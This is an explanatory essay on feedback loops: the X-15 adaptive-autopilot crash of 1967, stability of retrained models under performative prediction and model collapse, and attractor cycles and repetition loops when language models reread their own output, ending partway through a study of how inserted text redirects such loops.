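The MH-96 first flew on the X-15 on 20 December 1961 and was aboard for all 65 flights of the third aircraft, which reached as high as 354,200 feet (108 km). The autopilot had only two persistent failures, and the pilot noticed only one of them. On the simulator, it kept the aircraft controllable even when engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly the aircraft without assistance.

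Pilots rated the aircraft about as highly as the two X-15s with fixed-gain systems in most phases of flight. The MH-96 was clearly better above the atmosphere and during re-entry, when it damped most oscillations before the air became dense. Some of this advantage came from automatic modes that held the aircraft's attitude, rather than from adaptation. Thompson and Welsh concluded that the fixed-gain systems had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6 and that the need for an adaptive one was questionable.

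There had also been warnings in simulator tests and in flight. In the simulator, the autopilot's servos moved faster than the hydraulic actuators that drove the surfaces, and the mismatch shook the pilot's stick. Engineers slowed the servos to about the actuators' own limit of 26 degrees per second, but large commands at high gain could still require faster movement. The two halves of the X-15's horizontal tail controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch commands used up all the available speed, none was left for roll. NASA reports that this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. It published the record of one of them, in which a rather modest pitch command triggered the problem while the pitch gain was far above its critical value.

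### The flight of 15 November 1967

The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a presentation by Barshi, Statler and Orr, members of the NASA team that reviewed the accident.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system, until 10:33:53 |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
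| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the aircraft starts to yaw slowly to the right |
| 10:32:51 | The ground controller reports that the aircraft has passed its peak, at about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to the manual rocket controls |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns the aircraft leaves the spin, in an inverted dive at 45 degrees |
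| 10:34:37 | A limit cycle drives the control surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The aircraft got into trouble when its gain was too low. Above the atmosphere the X-15 steered with small rockets, which the MH-96 switched on automatically when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and off when it fell below 60%. In near-vacuum the gain should have stayed at its maximum, but electrical noise kept lowering it, so the automatic rockets were off for most of the time above the atmosphere. No instrument showed Adams that they were off. Thompson and Welsh add that the rockets had usually just come back on when he had a manoeuvre to perform, so the aircraft responded normally.

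After the peak, Adams began controlling the rockets manually with a separate stick. His main attitude display was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he apparently read it as if it were in its normal mode. His corrections turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. According to Thompson and Welsh, the automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been working. The aircraft was flying sideways at about 240,000 feet when it entered the spin.

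During the spin the gains rose to their maximum, because Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally reduced them. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and descended into denser air, where the control surfaces became more effective and the gain should have fallen. The pitch gain did not fall, and the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swept back and forth through a total of 20 degrees at a constant 26 degrees per second, so a full cycle took about 1.5 seconds and roughly eleven cycles fit into the 17 seconds before the break-up.

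A speed limit also adds a delay. Suppose the controller demands a sine wave of amplitude $D$, but the surface is always moving at its top speed and can only produce a triangular wave of amplitude $P$. The surface reverses only when the demand crosses its present position, so its peaks lag those of the demand by $\arccos(P/D)$. On the X-15, $P$ was 10 degrees. If the controller demanded 20 degrees each way, the surface would lag by 60 degrees of phase, or about a quarter of a second. A higher gain raises $D$ and so lengthens the delay, up to a quarter of a cycle.

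The same speed limit kept the motion of the surfaces bounded, so they settled into a limit cycle. The forces on the aircraft still grew as it descended, because the same movement of the tail produces more force in denser air, and air at 60,000 feet is roughly fifteen times as dense as at 120,000 feet. The forces eventually exceeded the strength of the airframe.

### What the competing explanations blame

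In the popular account, adaptation caused the crash. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), for example, says that the adaptive system made the aircraft start oscillating and that aerodynamic forces then broke it apart. This agrees with NASA's later review about the last seconds, but does not explain why the aircraft had entered a spin or why the gain was so high.

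Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, a group at MIT and Boeing, proposed a different mechanism in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the aircraft and a reconstructed MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spinning dive, while an oscillation kept the controller from adjusting its gain properly. When a modern adaptive controller replaced the MH-96, the simulated aircraft completed the flight with the same fault.

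Their conclusion that a modern controller would have brought every X-15 flight home safely goes well beyond this evidence. They worked from the radio transcript and said no flight-recorded data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published recordings of the gains and servo movements in 1970. Those recordings show noise lowering the gains, which is a different fault from the weakened tail surface in the simulation. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one entered its limit cycle after recovering. They describe a limit on how far the model's surfaces can move, but none on how fast. The modern controller also measured more variables, had a well-designed fixed controller underneath, and was built to tolerate the kind of fault the simulation introduced. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more cautious in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3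 Flight Revisited*, which examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

The NASA review gives much more weight to the electrical fault and to the people involved. Barshi and colleagues say that the arcing set off the accident and that management should have required environmental tests of the experiment before it flew. They say the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when signs of malfunction appeared. Controllers repeatedly told Adams that he was in good shape. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* notes that the accident board recommended a heading display for the control room and screening of future pilots for vertigo. The board suspected that Adams had been disoriented, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experimental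 manoeuvres.

| | Thompson and Welsh | Dydek and colleagues | Barshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Noise lowered the gain, then large signals kept it too high | The MH-96 could not cope with a sudden change in the aircraft and had no proof of stability | The design let a controller failure interfere with the pilot, and the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft |
| Actuator limits | Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final instability | The new controller allows for limited travel of the surfaces | The surfaces moved at their maximum rate, but this is not among the listed causes |
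| Electrical fault | It lowered the gains and so disabled the automatic rockets | It may have weakened one control surface, which started the loss of control | It set off the accident and left the pilot without reliable control |
| Pilot | Adams misread the display and had no warning of the gain problem | An automatic controller replaces him in the simulation | He misread the display and left the MH-96 engaged, under an extremely high workload |

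Thompson and Welsh have the best evidence on the controller because they could follow the recorded gains through the flight. They wrote that adaptation was not solely to blame but "cannot be absolved", since it was meant to work under such practical conditions. Barshi and colleagues add that the limit cycle would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. The combined evidence suggests that the electrical fault and the misread display led to the spin, and that the rule tying the rockets to the gain contributed. After the aircraft had come out of the spin, the excessive gain and the slow actuators destroyed it. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise attribute the loss of control to interactions between the electrical, control and instrument failures and the pilot's decisions.

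### What a proof of stability covers

Control theorists later developed adaptive controllers with proofs of stability. A minimal example is a system $\dot y = ay + u$ with an unknown constant $a$. The controller applies $u = -ky$ and raises its gain according to $\dot k = \gamma y^2$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. To show that this works, pick any number $k^*$ above $a$ and define

$$V = \tfrac12 y^2 + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

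Differentiating gives $\dot V = (a - k^*)\,y^2$, which is never positive. Both $y$ and $k$ therefore stay bounded, and $y$ goes to zero, even though the controller does not use the value of $a$.

The proof assumes that the equation describes the whole system. Real systems also have *unmodelled dynamics*, such as actuator lags and structural vibrations. Outside disturbances usually keep $y$ from staying at zero, so the gain in this example can only rise. A rising gain does no harm without lags, but with them it eventually passes the critical value.

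Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1985 that this problem affected the standard provably stable controllers of the time. In their best-known example, the controller is designed for the system $\dot y = -y + 2u$, but the actual system also contains a well-damped lag with a time constant of about 1/15 second. The lag makes the loop unstable at any constant feedback gain above about 17. Persistent disturbances, or commands at certain frequencies, could drive the adaptive gain past such a limit.

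One remedy is to put an upper bound on the adapted parameters, as Dydek and colleagues do in their X-15 controller. Their adaptive law also leaves out the part of the error caused by control surfaces reaching the end of their travel. This protects only against limits the designer has included. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) argued that the main practical obstacle to using adaptive controllers in aircraft was the lack of guaranteed safety margins against delays, disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. He calculated such margins numerically for the period when the controller is still adapting.

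Unmodelled dynamics can also produce cycles and chaos. Iven Mareels and Robert Bitmead found in 1986 that the gain of a simple adaptive controller can cycle or vary chaotically while the system's output still goes to zero. A small example shows how a cycle can arise. Let the system be

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,y_{t-1} + u_t,$$

and let the controller ignore the term with $b$. It applies $u_t = -k_t y_t$, where $k_t$ is its current estimate of $a$, and updates the estimate by $k_{t+1} = k_t + y_{t+1}/y_t$. If $b$ really is zero, this finds $a$ in one step.

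If $b$ is negative, the gain has a stable two-state cycle between $a + \sqrt{|b|/2}$ and $a - \sqrt{|b|/2}$. On this cycle, the size of the output is multiplied by $\sqrt{2|b|}$ at each step. For $b = -0.32$, the gain alternates forever between $a + 0.4$ and $a - 0.4$, while the output shrinks by 20% per step. If $b$ is positive, this cycle does not exist, and the gain can vary irregularly, with large jumps when the output passes close to zero.

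Adaptation makes this system less robust. A controller with its gain fixed at $a$ is stable whenever $|b|$ is below 1, but when the adaptive controller is on the two-state cycle, the output shrinks only if $|b|$ is below ½. At $b = -0.72$, the output on average shrinks by about 15% per step with the fixed gain and grows by 20% per step with the adaptive one.

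## Models retrained on data that their own predictions have changed

A published prediction can change the thing it predicts, whereas an autopilot's gain doesn't change the air around it. A video platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, so people watch them more and the prediction partly fulfils itself. A forecast of a short delay on one road can turn out wrong because drivers who see it all take that road and cause a jam. Researchers call this effect *performativity*, and Hardt (2026) illustrates it with both examples in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*.

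Companies usually respond by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that result, train a new model on those data and deploy it in turn. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, write this loop as an update rule. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data once that model is in use. Each round minimises the average loss $\ell$ on the latest data $z$:

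$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

In *repeated risk minimisation*, each new model is trained on data that the previous model's predictions have changed. The state of the system is the whole model, and one step is a complete training run. This method assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, whatever came before it.

### Stable models and best models

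A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is then the best model for the data it generates, so its owner sees no reason in those data to replace it. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. But a different model might have a lower loss on the data that *it* would generate. The model with the lowest loss on the data it generates is *performatively optimal*.

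Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature $x$ is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + 0.2x + 0.2\,\theta x$. Each retraining under squared error changes $\theta$ to $0.2 + 0.2\,\theta$, so $\theta$ converges to 0.25. The model then gives heads a 75% probability when $x = 1$, which is correct, and its average squared error is 0.1875.

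At $\theta = 1/3$ the model predicts 83% and the true figure is 77%, yet the average error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable and this outweighs the inaccuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A platform that steers reduces its error by changing what people do. A model's owner can check whether the model is stable by retraining once on current data. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because this depends on how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

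### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers. The *sensitivity* $\epsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by a distance $r$, the data points move by at most $\epsilon r$ on average. The loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and the *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how quickly its gradient changes when the parameters or the data change. If

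$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any start. Each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$.

This follows from comparing two deployed models that are a distance $r$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\epsilon r$, so the gradients of the two resulting losses differ by at most $\beta\epsilon r$. The first loss has zero gradient at its minimum, so the gradient of the second loss there is at most $\beta\epsilon r$. The second loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so its minimum is at most $\beta\epsilon r/\gamma$ away.

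Perdomo and colleagues also give a counterexample for each condition. Here they are with specific numbers:

| What goes wrong | Loss | Outcome $y$ after deploying $\theta$ | Successive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data jump | $(y-\theta)^2$ | 0 if $\theta \geq \tfrac12$, otherwise 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| The loss has no curvature | $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 | $0.1\,\theta$ | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
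| The gradient jumps | $C\max(-1, y\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, with $C$ large | $0.1\,\theta$ | 2, −5, 2, −5 |
| The data respond too strongly | $(y-\theta)^2$ | $1 + 1.5\,\theta$ | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 |

The first case could describe a bridge that drivers avoid as soon as the forecast probability of a jam reaches one half. No stable forecast exists, and the optimal forecast is one half, which is wrong by one half every day. In the second case, the loss is a straight line with its minimum at one end of the range. The sign of $y$ alone determines which end, so even very weak feedback causes full swings. In the third, a large $C$ forces $\theta$ to a kink at $-1/y$, which moves a lot with small changes in $y$ when $y$ is small. The last case has a stable model at −2, but each retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.5.

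The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using 18,357 real loan records. The applicants adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when adjusting was hard but failed to settle when it was easy. They also tried taking only one gradient step per deployment. This method converged at low sensitivities too, although none of the sensitivities they tried met the theorem's condition for it.

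### A linear example

The sensitivity $\epsilon$ measures the strength of the feedback but ignores its direction. Hardt's linear model includes both. If $f$ is the prediction, the average outcome is $s + bf$, where $s$ does not depend on the model and $b$ is the feedback strength. Positive $b$ means self-fulfilling predictions and negative $b$ self-defeating ones. The training loss is $(f-y)^2 + d f^2$, in which the second term is a penalty on large predictions. Its minimum is at the average outcome divided by $1+d$, so retraining gives

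$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+d}.$$

The fixed point is $s/(1+d-b)$, and every round multiplies the deviation from it by $b/(1+d)$. Retraining therefore converges when $b$ is between $-(1+d)$ and $1+d$.

Suppose that $f$ is the forecast delay on a road in minutes, with $s = 22$ and $b = -1.2$. Each extra minute in the forecast then scares off enough drivers to cut the actual delay by 1.2 minutes. The first forecast is 11 minutes:

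| Penalty | Multiplier | Successive forecasts (minutes) | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0$ | −1.2 | 11, 8.8, 11.4, 8.3, 12.1, 7.5 | 10 |
| $d = 0.5$ | −0.8 | 11, 5.9, 10.0, 6.7, 9.3, 7.2 | 8.1 |

The forecasts settle with the penalty but swing ever wider without it. A real delay cannot be negative, and adding this constraint to the model turns the growing swings into a limit cycle in which the forecast alternates between 0 and 22 minutes.

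The penalty causes a permanent error. When the forecast settles at 8.1 minutes, the actual delay is 12.2 minutes, about 50% longer. The error appears in every new batch of data, but the penalty prevents retraining from correcting it. Hardt points out that three successive models are enough to calculate the true fixed point. In the second row, the forecast changes by −5.13 and then by 4.11 minutes. The ratio of these changes is −0.8, and multiplying it by $1+d$ gives $b = -1.2$. This gives $s = 22$ and an accurate forecast of 10 minutes. The calculation works only if the feedback strength stays constant and the data have little noise. The accurate forecast also remains unstable under full retraining without the penalty.

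For self-defeating feedback, smaller steps avoid this drawback. If each round moves the forecast only a fraction $a$ of the way to the latest observed delay, the multiplier without a penalty is $1 - a(1-b)$. With $b = -1.2$ and $a = 0.5$, the multiplier is −0.1, and the forecasts go from 11 to 9.9 to 10.01, approaching the accurate value of 10. Smaller steps don't work for self-fulfilling feedback with $b$ above 1, because the multiplier is then above 1 for every positive $a$. Hardt proves a related result for training that takes one gradient step per observation. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the noise is limited, this training converges whenever $b$ is below $1+d$, however negative $b$ is.

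### When quality survives strong feedback

With strong self-fulfilling feedback, a platform might keep promoting whatever it happened to promote first. Hardt argues that this need not happen as long as some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. He calls this part the *stable signal*. For videos, it could be their quality.

Suppose the watch time of a video is its quality plus three times its predicted watch time. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of $d = 6$, the multiplier is 3/7 and each prediction settles at a quarter of the video's quality. If a video of quality 1 starts with a prediction of 10 and a video of quality 2 starts with a prediction of 1, the better video ranks first after five rounds. The penalty leaves the final predictions at 0.25 and 0.5, a seventh of the actual watch times of 1.75 and 3.5, but the ranking is correct.

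A platform that needs only the ranking can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The predictions form a vector with one coordinate per video, and $\varphi$ is the angle between it and the vector of true qualities. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal and $b$ is positive, Hardt proves that every round multiplies $\tan(\varphi/2)$ by at most $b/(\alpha+b)$. In his example, a click depends 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on quality. The factor is then 0.9, so it may take about 22 rounds to reduce the error tenfold.

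Rescaling does not help when feedback is strong and self-defeating. For $\alpha = 1$ and $b = -1.2$, the arrow almost always ends up alternating between two directions, each about 65 degrees from the true one.

The ranking also depends on feedback being equally strong for all videos. If it varies, the prediction for a video with signal $s$ and feedback $b$ settles at $s/(1+d-b)$. At $d = 6$, the prediction for a video of quality 1 with feedback 5.5 settles at 0.67, above the 0.5 for a video of quality 2 with feedback 3. Retraining converges here, but to the wrong ranking. Raising $d$ to 20 restores the right order and shrinks the predictions further.

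If the signal itself changes, for example with the seasons, the model has no fixed point to settle at. Hardt shows that retraining then approaches a cycle with the same period as the changes, provided the multipliers stay safely below 1 in size. He presents only theory, with no test on a real platform.

### Why stable models can be hard to find

When feedback is too strong for retraining to converge, no efficient method can find a stable model in all cases, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* by showing that the problem is *PPAD-complete*, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. The problem is hard even though a stable model always exists in their setting.

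The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that retraining converges when $\rho = \epsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, and the difficulty begins just above that. If an error of 0.001 in the measure of stability is allowed, there are hard cases with $\rho$ no higher than 1.07. Above 1, efficient algorithms exist only in a narrow band next to 1, and this band shrinks as the required precision rises. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without any unproven assumption, that a method that learns how the data respond only by retraining can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

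Some of the hard cases use squared error and a linear response, as Hardt's model does. A formula gives the stable point in Hardt's model, where predictions can take any value, but the hard cases confine each parameter to a range such as 0 to 1. At a stable point, each parameter is then at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. With 100 parameters there are $3^{100}$ such combinations, and the hard part is finding one that gives a stable point.

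A stronger penalty can always bring $\rho$ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may eliminate the meaningful stable models. Their results cover only the worst case and do not show that typical applications are hard. They leave open how hard the problem is in the standard model of people who adjust their features to pass a classifier, and suspect it may be easier there.

### Training on model-generated text

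The same loop arises when language models train on text written by earlier models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose parts of the original distribution, an effect now known as *model collapse*. The next section covers a different loop, in which text returns to a model as input while its weights stay fixed.

In a simple example of this, each language model reproduces the word frequencies of its training text exactly, and its successor learns only from $n$ words that it generates. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. Once it is absent, no later model can produce it. The system collapses even though each word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. The multiplier is exactly 1, so sampling errors persist and accumulate until only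 one word is left. This takes longer when $n$ is larger.

In Hardt's analysis, including a share $c$ of fresh real text in each training set multiplies the model's difference from the real distribution by $1-c$ every round. With 10% real text, the difference halves in about seven rounds. Sampling errors also stop accumulating, and in the simple model above their variance levels off at about five times the variance from one round of sampling.

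The initial difference can still disappear if the share of real text shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. This happens with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the difference remains forever.

Developers may also keep old data instead of replacing them. Hardt cites work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) as evidence that accumulating data can stabilise the loop. In the simple model, if developers discard nothing and each round adds as much generated text as there was real text at the start, each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total. The variance of the sampling errors then never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the original sample. If each batch replaced the last, the variance would be about 100 times that of the original sample after 100 rounds, provided the samples were large.

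Keeping all the data from earlier rounds slows the correction of older errors. Hardt finds that if a fraction $c$ of the data added each round is real, the difference from the real distribution falls roughly as $t^{-c}$ after $t$ rounds. With 10% real text, halving the difference means multiplying the total number of rounds by 1,024.

Hardt's formulas assume unlimited data and models that fit their training data perfectly, so they leave out the sampling errors that cause collapse in the simple model. The formulas show how strongly real data pull a model back, but not how large its errors will be in practice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the collapse of large language models as a hypothetical scenario. They also report a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining generative models on their own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

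### What has been measured

There is little doubt that predictions influence outcomes, but whether a deployed system meets the conditions for convergence depends on how strongly its data respond to a change of model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no work that measured this response by deploying a series of models and recording the data after each one. Such a study would cover only the models deployed, and could be expensive or unethical. Researchers instead use artificial data, or real data with an invented response, as in the loan simulation. The evidence for settling and cycling in this setting therefore comes from proofs and simulations.

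How quickly people respond also affects whether the loop settles. The basic theory assumes that people have finished reacting before the next round of training. Kehrenberg and colleagues estimate that traffic may reach a new equilibrium within hours of a change in route recommendations, whereas loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new scoring model. If the actual delay in the traffic example moves only halfway to its new equilibrium before each retraining, the multiplier is −0.1 instead of −1.2, so the loop settles even without a penalty.

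## Language models that read their own output

A language model's output can affect what it writes next, even without retraining. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the *context*, the text from which the model computes the next one. The weights stay fixed while the context changes, so the context is the system's state. The update rule consists of the model, its instructions and a program that decides which text to keep. A chat program usually appends each output to the transcript, whereas a program that revises a draft may replace the old version with the new one.

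The choice of the next token is usually random. The model computes a score $z$, called a *logit*, for every possible token, and the program picks a token with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the *temperature*. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring token. In the limit of zero temperature, called *greedy decoding*, the program always picks that token, so the update rule is deterministic.

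### What "attractor" means for text

As Farid points out, a context that grows at every step never returns to an earlier state. Such a system strictly has no fixed points or cycles, and can be said to loop only in its most recent tokens. If each text replaces the last, the system can return exactly to an earlier state, but random sampling can break the pattern again.

Researchers speak of an attractor when successive texts stay similar, so whether they find one depends on how they measure similarity. *Edit distance* measures how much of one text must change to match another. An *embedding* converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Two wordings of the same idea can be far apart in edit distance but close together as embeddings.

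### Repeated paraphrasing

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then to paraphrase their own paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions. In a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote "safeguard" in round 7, "protection" in round 8 and "safeguard" again in round 9.

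Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each text $T_i$ with the one from two rounds earlier:

$$\tau = 1 - \text{average of } d(T_i, T_{i-2}),$$

where $d$ is the edit distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for individual models included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing altogether would also score 1, so $\tau$ alone does not establish a cycle. The better evidence comes from comparing all pairs of rounds, which shows that the odd rounds resemble each other, the even rounds resemble each other, and the two groups differ.

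The proposed explanation for the two-step cycle is that paraphrasing is reversible: if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The instruction rules out repeating the current text, so a model with two preferred wordings alternates between them. Two other results fit this explanation. When the prompt also included the previous version and the model had to differ from both, the cycle had three steps instead of two. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a paragraph back and forth, also produced two-step cycles, with scores between 0.65 and 0.87.

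The cycle survived when Wang and colleagues chose among four prompts at random or alternated between four models. Raising the temperature made the texts more varied, but the alternation remained until the output became nonsense. Other changes weakened it:

| Change to the paraphrasing loop | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that demands varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms (5% of the text per round) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
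| Inserting or deleting words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The standard procedure favours repetition because, in each round, the program drew ten candidate paraphrases and passed on the most probable one. Choosing among the candidates at random reduced the periodicity with little loss of meaning, so the strength of the cycle depends partly on how the program around the model selects a paraphrase.

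### Changing only the instruction

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step loops with the same 8-billion-parameter model and temperature, both starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. In the other, Tacheny prompted it to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny then compared the embeddings on a similarity scale calibrated to human judgements.

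| | Fluency prompt | Negation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | about 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable groups of sentences | 1, 2 or 5, depending on the threshold | none |

Tacheny concludes that the fluency loop converges and that the negation loop wanders without settling. He reports no oscillation, but from step 3 to step 13 the sentences he prints for the fluency loop alternate between music bridging cultural divides, at odd steps, and music transcending cultural boundaries, at even steps. The two phrases mean nearly the same, so their embeddings are close together and the loop appears to settle. His result is therefore compatible with the two-step cycles that Wang and colleagues found by measuring wording.

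The meaning also drifted, although the prompt told the model to preserve it exactly. By step 50 the sentence described music as a unifying force "for centuries" and mentioned a profound emotional experience. Small changes from one rewrite to the next had added up.

Perfect negation would produce a two-step cycle, because negating a sentence twice restores it. The second prompt also asks for a summary and abstraction, which discard information. This may be why the loop did not return to its starting sentence. Tacheny calls the motion unbounded, but all his embeddings are vectors of length 1, so it cannot be unbounded in the usual sense. Fifty random steps are also too few to distinguish chaos from noise or a slow return. The experiment shows that the instruction can change a loop's behaviour, but it covers only one model and one starting sentence.

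### Repetition loops and temperature

A model can also get stuck within a single piece of text and repeat a phrase until it reaches the length limit. Farid had two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens each using greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop, typically about 22 tokens long.

Sampling at a positive temperature gives the text a chance to leave the loop. Suppose that the next token of the loop leads its closest rival by a logit gap $\Delta$, and that all other tokens are negligible. The probability of leaving at that point is

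$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/T}},$$

which is close to $e^{-\Delta/T}$ when the gap is large. This is the same exponential factor as for a particle escaping from a well, with the gap as the depth and the temperature as the noise.

The well deepens while the text stays in it, because each repetition in the context makes another more likely. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. At $T = 0.5$, a gap of 0.36 gives a 33% chance of leaving, and a gap of 3.63 gives 0.07%.

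Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap grows. If the gap grew as $\gamma \ln c$ with the number of cycles $c$, the chance of leaving the loop in cycle $c$ at temperature $T$ would fall roughly as $c^{-\gamma/T}$. For $T$ below $\gamma$, these chances have a finite sum, so the text might never leave the loop. But in most of the measured loops, the gap levelled off within a few cycles, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. Such a loop must eventually end at any positive temperature, though this may take far longer than the generation lasts.

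If the gap has levelled off at $\Delta_\infty$ and $m$ tokens offer an equally easy exit, about half of all runs leave within $N$ cycles when $N m\,e^{-\Delta_\infty/T} = \ln 2$. Solving for the temperature gives

$$T_{1/2} = \frac{\Delta_\infty}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)}.$$

The temperature needed to escape therefore falls slowly as the generation gets longer. For GPT-2, Farid calculated a median of 0.67 to escape within one cycle and 0.40 within 1,024. At a temperature of 0.5, most loops would last one cycle but not a thousand. Larger models needed higher temperatures. Over 16 cycles, the median was 0.43 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.64 for one with a billion.

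When GPT-2 generated 200 tokens by ordinary sampling, 68% of its texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. But high temperatures made the text incoherent. By Farid's measures, which compare repetition and predictability with those of human writing, GPT-2's output was most often coherent at 0.8 (82%), and less than 25% of it was coherent at 0.6 or 0.9.

Farid also tried raising the temperature only when the program detected a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive because the repeated phrases were still in the context and made further repetition more likely.

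A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, failed differently on 18 school mathematics problems. At a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, never repeating itself exactly, and 13 of its 18 attempts ran out of space. This pattern of rewording resembles recurrence more than a cycle, and a program that looks only for exact repetition would miss it.

There is less evidence of chaos. Farid cites Jones (2026), who studied a modified loop that feeds back an average over all possible next tokens instead of choosing one. This makes the update rule smooth and deterministic, and changing the temperature moves the loop through period doubling into chaos. Farid reports that nobody has yet measured the Lyapunov exponent for ordinary text generation.

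### How hard it is to redirect a loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested how much inserted text is needed to move a GPT-4o-mini loop to a different kind of output. He ran 30-step loops in which each output was appended to the transcript, replaced it, or became a turn in a dialogue. He grouped the final texts by their embeddings and compared runs with inserted text to runs without it. The main results cover the first two kinds of loop.

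Two undisturbed runs of the same appending loop ended in different groups about 35% of the time, only because of random sampling. The measured effect of a disturbance has to exceed this baseline. When Kaplanski inserted text written to look like a natural continuation, 40 tokens were enough for about half of the runs to end in a different group from the matching undisturbed runs. With 400 tokens, about 67% did, which is 32 percentage points above the baseline.

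A different final group does not prove that the inserted text moved the loop and kept it there. Kaplanski therefore also counted runs that left their original group at the insertion and were still outside it at the end. A stricter count required them to end in the same new group that they had entered. Both depended on how much of the transcript the program kept:

| | Last 12,000 characters kept | Whole transcript kept |
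|---|---|---|
| Still outside the original group | about 36% at 400 tokens | about 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% at 1,500 |
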